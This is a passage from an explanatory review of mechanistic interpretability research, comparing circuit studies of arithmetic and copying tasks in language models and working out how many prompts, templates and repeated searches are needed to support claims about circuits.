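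They also looked for problems that the model solved as a word problem or in code but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

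The paper concludes that failures in one format mostly come from a shared circuit being in the wrong state. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the 97 per cent result. In Llama 3 8B, layer 19 was the first layer where a linear probe could recover the answer in more than half of the test problems, in all three formats. Many of the copied activations come from that layer or later, so they may just carry the finished answer from one run to the other. That would show that the formats share a way of outputting the answer, but not that they share the calculation. The test that kept only the shared neurons is better evidence of a shared calculation, because the model had to work out each answer in its own format.

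The shared neurons may not have exactly the same function in each format, either. The researchers matched them to types of rule, such as a range for one of the numbers or a remainder for the total. Only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons had the same match in all three formats, although the partial agreement was well above chance.

The table sets the three studies side by side for addition.

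| Wording | Circuit found on symbols (Rai and colleagues) | Restricted route (Mamidanna and colleagues) | Shared late neurons (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Faithfulness of 1.00 | Preserves 100% of correct answers | Not tested |
| Word problem | Not tested | Preserves 0.5% | Activations from this format correct over 97% of failures in symbols |
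| Python code | Not tested | Preserves 0.1% | Activations from this format correct over 97% of failures in symbols |

The last two columns don't conflict, because they concern different parts of the model. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted how information reaches the last token and left the late MLP blocks alone. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* restricted the late MLP neurons and left the attention heads and earlier layers alone. The paper states that it did not test whether the numbers also take the same routes across formats. The simplest reading of both results is that the numbers arrive by different routes and many of the same neurons then turn them into an answer.

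Mamidanna and colleagues say the failures occur because the model needs additional components to understand a story or a program. Their method suggests a narrower explanation. The averages in the first 15 layers keep the fixed words of a template and remove only information about particular numbers. If the researchers built the averages for the cookie problem in the same way, the restricted model still had the general meaning of the words but could not move a number from one token to another in the early layers. In a program such as "a = 36; b = 59; print(a + b)", the model may need to copy 36 from the first "a" to the second before it can add the two numbers.

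An experiment could test this by letting numbers move between tokens in the early layers while keeping only the shared neurons in the late ones. If the model then solved word problems and code, that would strongly support the different-routes explanation. If it failed, one of the two studies probably missed something about how the routes and neurons work together.

These results suggest that a circuit found by studying "36+59=" would probably also work on a direct question about the same sum, at least in Llama models of this size. Some of its late neurons would probably matter in a word problem too, but its attention heads are a much less reliable guide to how the model finds the numbers there.

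### Longer numbers in the same wording

A circuit can also change when the wording stays the same and the numbers get longer. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks, one for each pair of number lengths from one to eight digits. Every prompt had three worked examples followed by "a + b =". Sun scored each of the model's more than 79,000 connections on every subtask and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

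With a threshold of 0.6 for counting two circuits as equivalent, the subtasks formed about five families:

- both numbers have the same length;
- the lengths differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has one digit.

The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one family, which suggests that some connections matter for all kinds of addition. As the threshold approaches 1, every subtask becomes its own family. Saying that the model has exactly five addition circuits would therefore be misleading.

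The families correspond to differences in accuracy, which Sun measured on 1,000 problems per subtask. The model did better when the longer number came first, and swapping the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A system that fully used the fact that a+b equals b+a would be equally accurate in either order. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

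This evidence is correlational, so the change of circuit may not cause the errors. Some of the difference between families may also come from handling a longer prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues note that Gemma models split numbers into single digits, so a longer number adds tokens and shifts the position of every token after it. At the 0.6 threshold, 36+59 belongs with 123+456, where both numbers also have the same length, and not with 136+59, which has only one more digit than 36+59.

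## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Circuits differ between prompts, wordings and number lengths, but a circuit is only a list of parts, and different sets of parts may carry out the same computation. Low overlap between the circuits for 36+59 and 12+33 would therefore be weak evidence that the model adds the two pairs of numbers differently.

Redundancy could easily produce such a result. Suppose a model has two groups of neurons, P and Q, and either can supply the last digit of 36+59. Both pass it through the same later component, R. An automatic search tests the parts one at a time and deletes any whose removal barely changes the output. If it tests P first, it deletes P, because Q still supplies the digit. Deleting Q would now change the answer, so the search keeps Q and returns Q and R. If it had started with Q, it would have returned P and R. Both circuits give 95,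 but they share only R, one of the three parts.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and counts a circuit as incomplete unless it includes both inputs. Removing Q and R from the full model would not reveal the missing group, because P also depends on R.

P and Q might do the same calculation, with both looking up 6+9, or Q might have stored the whole sum 36+59. If both look up 6+9, both circuits should also work on 16+29, but if Q stored the whole sum, only the circuit with P should work there.

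### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the counterfactual prompt, other random words replace the final five, so there is no pattern to copy.

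In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. The bands ranged from fairly rare to very common in the models' training data. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands according to natural frequency. The researchers drew three datasets for each condition and searched for a circuit in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, deletes connections one at a time, much as in the example above.

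The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model they averaged 2,277 connections, but only 350 appeared in all 15 circuits. However, much of this variation was unrelated to word frequency. Two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. This difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' performance, and at least 99 per cent of it in every model above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of only 12.4 per cent, against 87.9 per cent for the full circuits. Connections found in only one condition could not do the task alone, and around nine in ten of them appeared in just one of the three searches.

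### Trying each circuit on other words

Makou and colleagues also started with the connections common to all conditions, added those specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The lowest efficiency for any model was 81 per cent. Connections that helped with only one band would have scored close to zero.

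The added connections, which the paper describes as unique to one condition, probably included some shared by two, three or four conditions, because in all five models the average gain equals the entire gap between the common connections and the full circuit. The test is therefore good evidence that whole circuits work on other bands, but weaker evidence about the unique connections.

Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, while circuits found on the more common bands scored 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Rare words are harder, but the rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83 per cent on them, 11 points higher than the transferred circuits. This shortfall resembles the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found between variants of a task. Makou and colleagues attributed the unevenness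 to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words.

In another test, the researchers swapped internal states by taking the running vector at the last position of one prompt and inserting it into a prompt with words from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

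These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and near the last in the other two. The vector may already contain the finished answer by then, so the swaps show that the bands share a way of outputting the word but are weak evidence that the earlier steps are the same.

### Could the tests have missed a difference?

Finding no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. After the other, it had to look up the final token in a memorised table and ignore the rest of the prompt.

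Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. In one model, removing the attention heads after the first layer cut accuracy on copying from 100 per cent to zero and left the memorised rule intact. Removing the MLP blocks in those layers cut accuracy on the memorised rule to 20 per cent and barely affected copying.

The researchers then applied their usual search and transfer tests to these six models. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was slightly below zero. The method can therefore detect two cleanly separated mechanisms in a tiny model, though it might miss a partial difference in a large one.

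Makou and colleagues estimate that their transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own condition, depending on the model. They found a statistically significant advantage in all five models, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points. They attribute it to the ablation method, because it almost disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zeros left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so there was little room to measure an advantage. With averages instead of zeros, the largest model's advantage was 4.8 points, though this was not statistically significant. The evidence rules out large differences between the bands better than small ones.

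A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94 to 99 per cent between the three bands matched for word length. It used a single sentence structure, so it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that agreement circuits differ between structures.

### Two ways to score a circuit

The same circuit can look almost complete or almost useless depending on which connections researchers leave active. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. If the search selected one of a head's 200 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

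In the largest Pythia model, the connections shared by all five conditions scored 12.4 per cent at the edge level and 97.4 per cent at the source level. A researcher who used only the source-level score could conclude that this small shared set explains the behaviour, when most of the performance comes from other connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached a very different conclusion from Makou and colleagues. It varied seven analysis choices for IOI, the name-completion task, in GPT-2 small and obtained circuits from 7,561 combinations of settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections. Of the two most common summaries of the results, one placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other mainly in late layers.

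Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable because they tended to get different prompts right. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015. Two circuits that are each right on 95 per cent of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on 90.5 per cent of them and have a kappa of zero.

Circuits with a kappa near zero could still share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues also found values near zero between circuits from the same band, although those circuits performed equally well on each other's data. Circuits missing different connections could make different errors even if their main computation were the same. Many of Mahale's circuits also performed poorly. Average accuracy across circuit sizes ranged from 95 per cent to 51 per cent, which is about what guessing between the two names would give.

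### Several explanations for one network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

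They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activations. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for each in the network:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Two algorithms that always give the same output but use different intermediate steps both passed the test perfectly. There were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons so that changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. This is called non-identifiability, which means that incompatible explanations pass the same test, so the test can't distinguish between them.

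Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger but also does far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate.

"Exclusive or" has only four basic inputs, so it offers few chances to eliminate a rival explanation. The 10,000 two-digit sums offer many more.

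Matching tests can also be too permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper even matches an algorithm for IOI to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. A match is therefore informative only if the mapping is restricted, for example to linear functions.

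Language models can also have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each circuit chose the correct name every time when everything outside it was set to zero.

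Earlier studies had found backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their two circuits are different from these because both support the task in normal operation, but their figures make this less certain. Removing the first circuit left about 93 per cent of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. The second circuit works in isolation, but it didn't take over inside the rest of the model. The search also chose connections that work when all others are set to zero, which never happens in normal use.

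Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested smaller groups of neurons on questions that need two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Giving 12 neurons the activations from the first-step question often made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

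### When two interpretations count as the same

Whether two mechanisms are the same can depend on how closely researchers look. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two algorithms that small networks learn for modular addition, in which totals wrap round like hours on a clock. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates to find the angle of the total. The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice contains that point.

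Two later papers dispute the distinction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that both kinds of network use the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common method, based on combining approximate remainders, despite low-level differences. Researchers could still count two algorithms if they compare individual operations rather than the overall strategy.

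Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a formal rule. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every model, so they estimate equivalence as follows:

1. Make a variant of model 1 by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged.
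2. Compare activations to see whether model 1 is at least as close to its own variant as to model 2.
3. Do the same starting from model 2, and repeat both comparisons n times.
4. Count the comparisons in which the model's own variant was at least as close, call the total s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, the variant should win about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If it wins all of them, s is 2n and the score is 0.

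Sun and Toneva tested the score on 600 models that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the models from six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting scored 0.01. The method can therefore detect degrees of similarity, at least when the true algorithms are known.

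They then applied it to IOI. Average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method still needs a known circuit, because altering an important part could change the mechanism.

### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

Overlap is easier to interpret alongside a transfer test.

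| | Each circuit works on the other's prompts | At least one circuit fails on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Low overlap | One mechanism with interchangeable parts, or circuits that each contain several mechanisms | Different mechanisms, or a circuit that lacks some necessary parts |
| High overlap | Probably one mechanism, although shared parts may carry different signals | The few parts that differ are important |

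The amount of overlap between circuits therefore doesn't settle whether they share a general mechanism. A transfer test is more informative because it measures what the circuit does, but a circuit can pass one without implementing a general mechanism. For example, Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits worked on two unrelated tasks because they contained parts for both.

A part can also matter on every prompt without contributing to the calculation. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The correct answer's lead fell by 27 per cent on the original questions and 24 per cent on new ones. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on all of them. An arithmetic neuron that only makes the model more likely to output a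 number could pass a transfer test in the same way. Swapping in its activations from another sum would show whether it carries anything specific to 36+59.

A study of 36+59 alone can't test its circuit on other prompts. It can show that the circuit's parts are not unique by changing the search settings, or by testing subsets as Yavuz did, but every circuit it accepts will have passed on only that sum. It also can't use Sun and Toneva's score, because a linear mapping can turn any single non-zero vector into any other, so all models would look equally similar on one prompt.

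## How many prompts are enough for each kind of claim?

The number of prompts needed depends on the claim. One prompt can be enough to show that something happens inside a model, but a claim that a circuit never fails on two-digit sums may need all 10,000 of them. The number needed to estimate an average depends on how much the effect varies between prompts, and the number needed for a claim about failures depends on how rare they are. Support for a claim about every wording depends mainly on how many wordings are tested. The calculations below use the conventional 95 per cent level, at which a correct method misses the true value in about one study in twenty.

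### The average effect of a component

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average effect of one attention head over all sums of the form "a+b=". She draws n sums at random, gives each a counterfactual, and patches the head on every pair. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for averages of this kind. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. If the margin is to be a fraction d of the average, then

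n = (1.96 × CV / d)²

where CV is the coefficient of variation. Exact patching effects in GPT-2 small often had a CV of about 0.5. For a margin of plus or minus 10 per cent, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 96.04, so she needs 97 sums. EAP scores often had a CV above 1. At exactly 1, the formula gives 384.16, or 385 sums. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The width of the confidence interval can't be estimated from one prompt alone, because the formula for the standard deviation divides by n − 1 and so gives zero divided by zero. If the researcher borrowed a coefficient of variation of 0.5 from another study and assumed a normal distribution, the margin of error would be 98 per cent of the average.

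The formula assumes that she draws the sums independently and at random from the range in the claim. It also assumes that she chooses the counterfactuals by a fixed rule, because a different rule would give a different average. Extra prompts can't correct a biased method. With more prompts, the sample average of EAP scores approaches the average EAP score over the whole range, which may differ from the average effect of actual patching.

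A percentage margin makes little sense for a part that hardly matters. If a connection's effect averages 0.05 logits with a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating it to within 10 per cent would take 38,416 independent prompts, nearly four times the number of two-digit sums. A margin in logits is more sensible. Estimating the same effect to within 0.15 logits takes only 43 prompts, which is enough to tell this connection from one with an average effect of 1.5.

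A study that covers many parts at once needs more prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so about 1,600 of their 95 per cent intervals would miss the true value by chance. To have a 95 per cent chance that no interval misses, the researcher can replace the multiplier 1.96 with about 4.8. With a CV of 0.5, she needs about 580 prompts instead of 97.

A circuit also depends on which connections rank above others. Suppose two connections have average effects of 1.5 and 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.75, and their effects correlate at 0.5 across sums. The difference between them also has a standard deviation of 0.75, and a study would need about 440 sums to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. In a study of 100 sums, two connections this close to the cut-off could easily swap places.

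Compute limits how many prompts a researcher can patch exactly. By Méloux and colleagues' count, exact patching takes two runs per connection per prompt, so patching all of GPT-2 small's connections on 97 prompts would take about 6.3 million runs. Patching ten chosen connections on the same 97 prompts would take 1,940 runs.

### Rare failures

A good average can hide a small group of failures. For example, a circuit might fail on every sum that adds 0 to the first number and still work on the other 99 per cent.

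Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on n randomly chosen sums. If it fails on a fraction p of all sums, the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
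| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One successful prompt is therefore compatible with a circuit that fails on almost every other sum. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models and also arrives at 299 prompts for a rate of 1 per cent. It traces the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

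A researcher who wants a bound of 5 per cent needs 93 prompts instead of 59 if she accepts one failure. She has to decide this in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks good would make the bound too low.

A clean result also does little to distinguish between two low failure rates. In one of Kaur's examples, all 520 prompts pass, and the true failure rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

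The same formula gives the chance of including a particular kind of prompt. One sum in 100 adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, in that order. A researcher therefore needs 299 random sums for a 95 per cent chance of testing at least one such sum.

### How badly can a circuit fail?

Counting failures treats every disagreement alike, although some are much larger. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the size of each disagreement with the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the full model give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. They wanted an upper bound on a high percentile of these divergences, such as the value that 95 per cent of them stay below.

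Their method draws n independent pairs of an input and a counterfactual, and sorts the divergences from smallest to largest. The bound is the value at position k, where k is (p + ε)n rounded up. Here p is the percentile written as a fraction, and ε is a safety margin. The bound is too low only if at least k of the n divergences fall below the true percentile. Each one does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, gives the chance of success:

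P(bound is high enough) = P(at most k − 1 of the n divergences fall below the true percentile)

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used this result to calculate how many samples different targets need. The last column below follows from the formula for k.

| Percentile | Safety margin | Samples for 95% confidence | Value that serves as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 59 | The largest |
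| 95th | 1 point | 1,282 | The 52nd largest |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 1,049 | The 6th largest |

With 59 samples, the same number as before, the bound is the largest divergence seen. It is too low only if all 59 samples fall below the 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Taking the largest value is safe but can greatly overstate the percentile. The 1,282 samples give a tighter bound, because the researcher can ignore the 51 largest values and use the next largest as the bound.

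They then tested three published circuits, including the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For each task they paired every one of 1,000 inputs with every one of 1,000 counterfactuals, making a million pairs. Each input appears in 1,000 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the researchers suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 samples when applying the theorem.

The IOI circuit failed on some ordinary sentences. After "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the full model's top answer was "Erica", but the circuit's was "them" with several of the counterfactuals. Of the ten worst pairs, six had a kiss or a necklace in the input and the other four had a basketball. The researchers suspect that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but did not identify them.

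These counterfactuals could mention a different place and object from the input, which is a harder test than the circuit's original one. When the place and object had to match, the average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The worst case was still 8.83, and kisses and necklaces were again common among the worst inputs. In one of them, Rachel gives a kiss, and the circuit predicts Rachel as the recipient while the full model correctly predicts Joshua. The circuit for the greater-than task did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

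The IOI dataset has eight objects, each equally likely, so a random prompt has a 12.5 per cent chance of having "kiss" as its object. The chance that none of ten random prompts has it is about 26 per cent, and bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes 23 prompts.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to test a claim that a circuit never fails. If the circuit failed on exactly one of the 10,000 two-digit sums, a researcher would have to test 9,500 different sums for a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure, so she might as well test them all. Inputs that vary continuously cannot all be tested, and the alternative is a mathematical proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that circuits checked on sampled inputs were much less robust over the surrounding range of inputs than circuits proved to work throughout it. The proved circuits were of similar size but took longer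 to find.

### When a few chosen prompts are enough

A study can need far fewer prompts if two explanations make very different predictions. Suppose one account of addition predicts that swapping a group of neurons between two sums will change only the units digit in 90 per cent of cases, and another predicts 10 per cent. If the swap does anything else on one random sum, that failure is nine times as likely under the second account as under the first. Three such failures on independently chosen sums are 729 times as likely.

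Kaur calculates that when one account predicts a change in 90 per cent of swaps and the other in 10 per cent, a single swap can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test to separate failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. The swap provides more evidence because the two predictions are further apart. If both accounts predicted the change in 90 per cent of cases, no number of swaps would separate them. The calculation compares only these two accounts, so it can't show that either is right.

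### Prompts that share a wording

For a claim about "a+b=", 1,000 random sums in that form count as 1,000 independent prompts. For a claim about addition in any wording, they count as far fewer, because they all share whatever is peculiar to that wording. The effective sample size is

effective size = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where N is the total number of prompts, m is the number per template, and r is the correlation between prompts with the same template. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and defines r as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The formula assumes equal groups, although the average group size is a reasonable substitute when they differ. It also assumes that the templates are a random sample of those in the claim.

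With an illustrative r of 0.3, 1,000 prompts have these effective sizes:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 3 |
| 10 | 100 | about 33 |
| 100 | 10 | about 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Prompts from one template count as at most 1/r independent prompts, which is 3.3 here, no matter how many there are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for human ratings of AI answers. The MIB benchmark has tens of thousands of arithmetic questions, but they use only six wordings for each pair of numbers. If r were 0.3, those questions would count as at most 20 independent prompts for a claim about all wordings.

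Reaching a given effective size therefore takes far fewer prompts if you add templates than if you add sums. The table shows four ways to reach an effective size of 97 when r is 0.3.

| Templates | Sums per template | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1 | 97 |
| 64 | 2 | 128 |
| 36 | 10 | 360 |
| 30 | 76 | 2,280 |

With 29 templates, no number of sums would be enough.

The results depend heavily on r. With r at 0.1, 1,000 prompts from one template would count as about 10, and with r at 0.6, as fewer than 2. Studies of model outputs give a rough idea of plausible values. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt, which reduced 2,400 responses to an effective 407. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, equivalent to losing about nine tenths of the questions.

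Neither figure comes from circuit patching, where r could vary by task. It may be high for subject-verb agreement, since Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some templates' circuits, and lower for simple rewordings of addition. A study with one template can't estimate r, because that requires comparing templates.

For repeated runs of one prompt at near-zero temperature, r is 1, so twenty runs have an effective size of 20 / (1 + 19), or 1. Even repeats that vary can add little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

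Lowering the temperature can increase the number of prompts needed to estimate a model's accuracy. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the researcher scores each question by that probability, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every score becomes either 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4, so she needs three times as many questions for the same margin of error. Activations and logits for the first answer token don't have this problem.

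### Repeating the search

Even a large set of prompts yields only one circuit, so it can't directly show how much the search's result varies. For models with a billion or more parameters, Makou and colleagues recommend running the complete search at least five times, each time on a new dataset.

The recommendation comes from a power analysis, which estimates how likely a study is to detect a difference of a given size. The researchers estimated that they needed two to five draws per group to detect small differences between the overlap of circuits from the same group of words and the overlap of circuits from different groups. Five is therefore a sensible minimum for comparing circuits between conditions. It gives ten pairs of circuits to compare, while three draws give only three. There is no particular reason to use five for other claims.

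Repeated draws also help separate stable connections from accidental ones. Suppose a search selects an important connection 90 per cent of the time and a marginal one 20 per cent of the time. If the researcher keeps only connections found in most of the draws, the chances of keeping each are as follows:

| Independent draws | Important connection | Marginal connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
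| 3 | 97% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 6% |

In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections recurred in all three draws from the same group of words. Combining draws by majority vote raised the circuits' accuracy by about five percentage points. The researchers stopped at three draws because finding the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten hours each.

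Agreement between draws needs a baseline, because large circuits chosen from a small pool overlap even when they are selected at random. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), circuits from repeated searches of the same model had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size from the same candidates had an index of 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap was weak evidence of a stable circuit.

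### What the usual sample sizes can support

Recent studies mostly use between 100 and 1,000 prompts to find a circuit. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 per arithmetic operation and another 100 for testing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also uses 100 prompts per search, but repeats the search 30 times for each task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, uses 256 prompts for the search and 256 for evaluation by default, and checks stability with three resampled datasets. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses 500 for the search and 500 for evaluation. Wu and colleagues drew sets of 1,000 prompts.

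The table shows what these sizes can support if the prompts are independent and cover the range in the claim.

| Prompts | Margin on an average, CV of 0.5 | Margin on an average, CV of 1 | Upper bound on failures if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10% | ±20% | 3% |
| 256 | ±6% | ±12% | 1.2% |
| 500 | ±4% | ±9% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±3% | ±6% | 0.3% |

These sizes are adequate for many claims about averages but less so for claims about rare failures, and a large sample in one wording gives little support to a claim about every wording. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann studied 500 prompts per dataset, all of the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". That is plenty for an average over this template, but with an r of 0.3, the 500 prompts would count as about three for a claim about all wordings.

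Many studies also keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain how the model adds correctly, but the results don't show how it reaches wrong answers.

### A plan for two-digit addition

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a circuit explains how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers every prompt of the form "a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. She would also like to know whether the circuit works in other wordings. She could proceed as follows:

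1. Run the model once on all 10,000 sums. This gives its exact accuracy on the template, with no sampling error.
2. Draw five separate sets of 400 sums, give each sum a random counterfactual, and search for a circuit in each set using a gradient method. The sets have 400 sums because gradient scores can have a CV of about 1, which calls for 385.
3. Keep the connections that appear in at least three of the five circuits.
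4. Patch the 50 highest-scoring connections exactly on 400 sums, to check the gradient estimates.
5. Run the combined circuit on the 8,000 sums that played no part in the search.
6. Collect 60 other wordings and test the circuit on ten random sums in each.

The exact patching in step 4 takes about 40,000 runs. Patching all of the model's roughly one million connections this way would take about 800 million runs, so she has to use gradients for the search. If the check shows a CV well above 1, she should enlarge the five sets and search again.

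Testing a finished circuit takes much less compute, because each sum needs only a few runs, so she can test it on all 8,000 remaining sums. If the circuit disagrees with the model on 40 of them, its failure rate on those sums is exactly 0.5 per cent. If she could test only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and found three failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.8 per cent.

The result from the other wordings is less precise. With an r of 0.3, the 600 prompts have an effective sample size of about 162, so the margin of error on an average with a CV of 1 is about 15 per cent. If the circuit passes all ten sums in every wording, the researcher can conclude that it would fail this test in fewer than 5 per cent of wordings. The test is easy, however, since a circuit that fails on a quarter of the sums in a wording would still pass all ten about one time in 18.

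She also has to decide which wordings the claim covers. Sixty wordings she made up herself could all resemble one another. If the claim is about how people ask for sums in practice, she could draw the wordings at random from a collection of real requests.

Studying longer numbers would take more prompts. Estimating a component's average effect to within 10 per cent would take 97 prompts for each of Sun's 64 combinations of number lengths, or 6,208 in total, even with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and a single wording.

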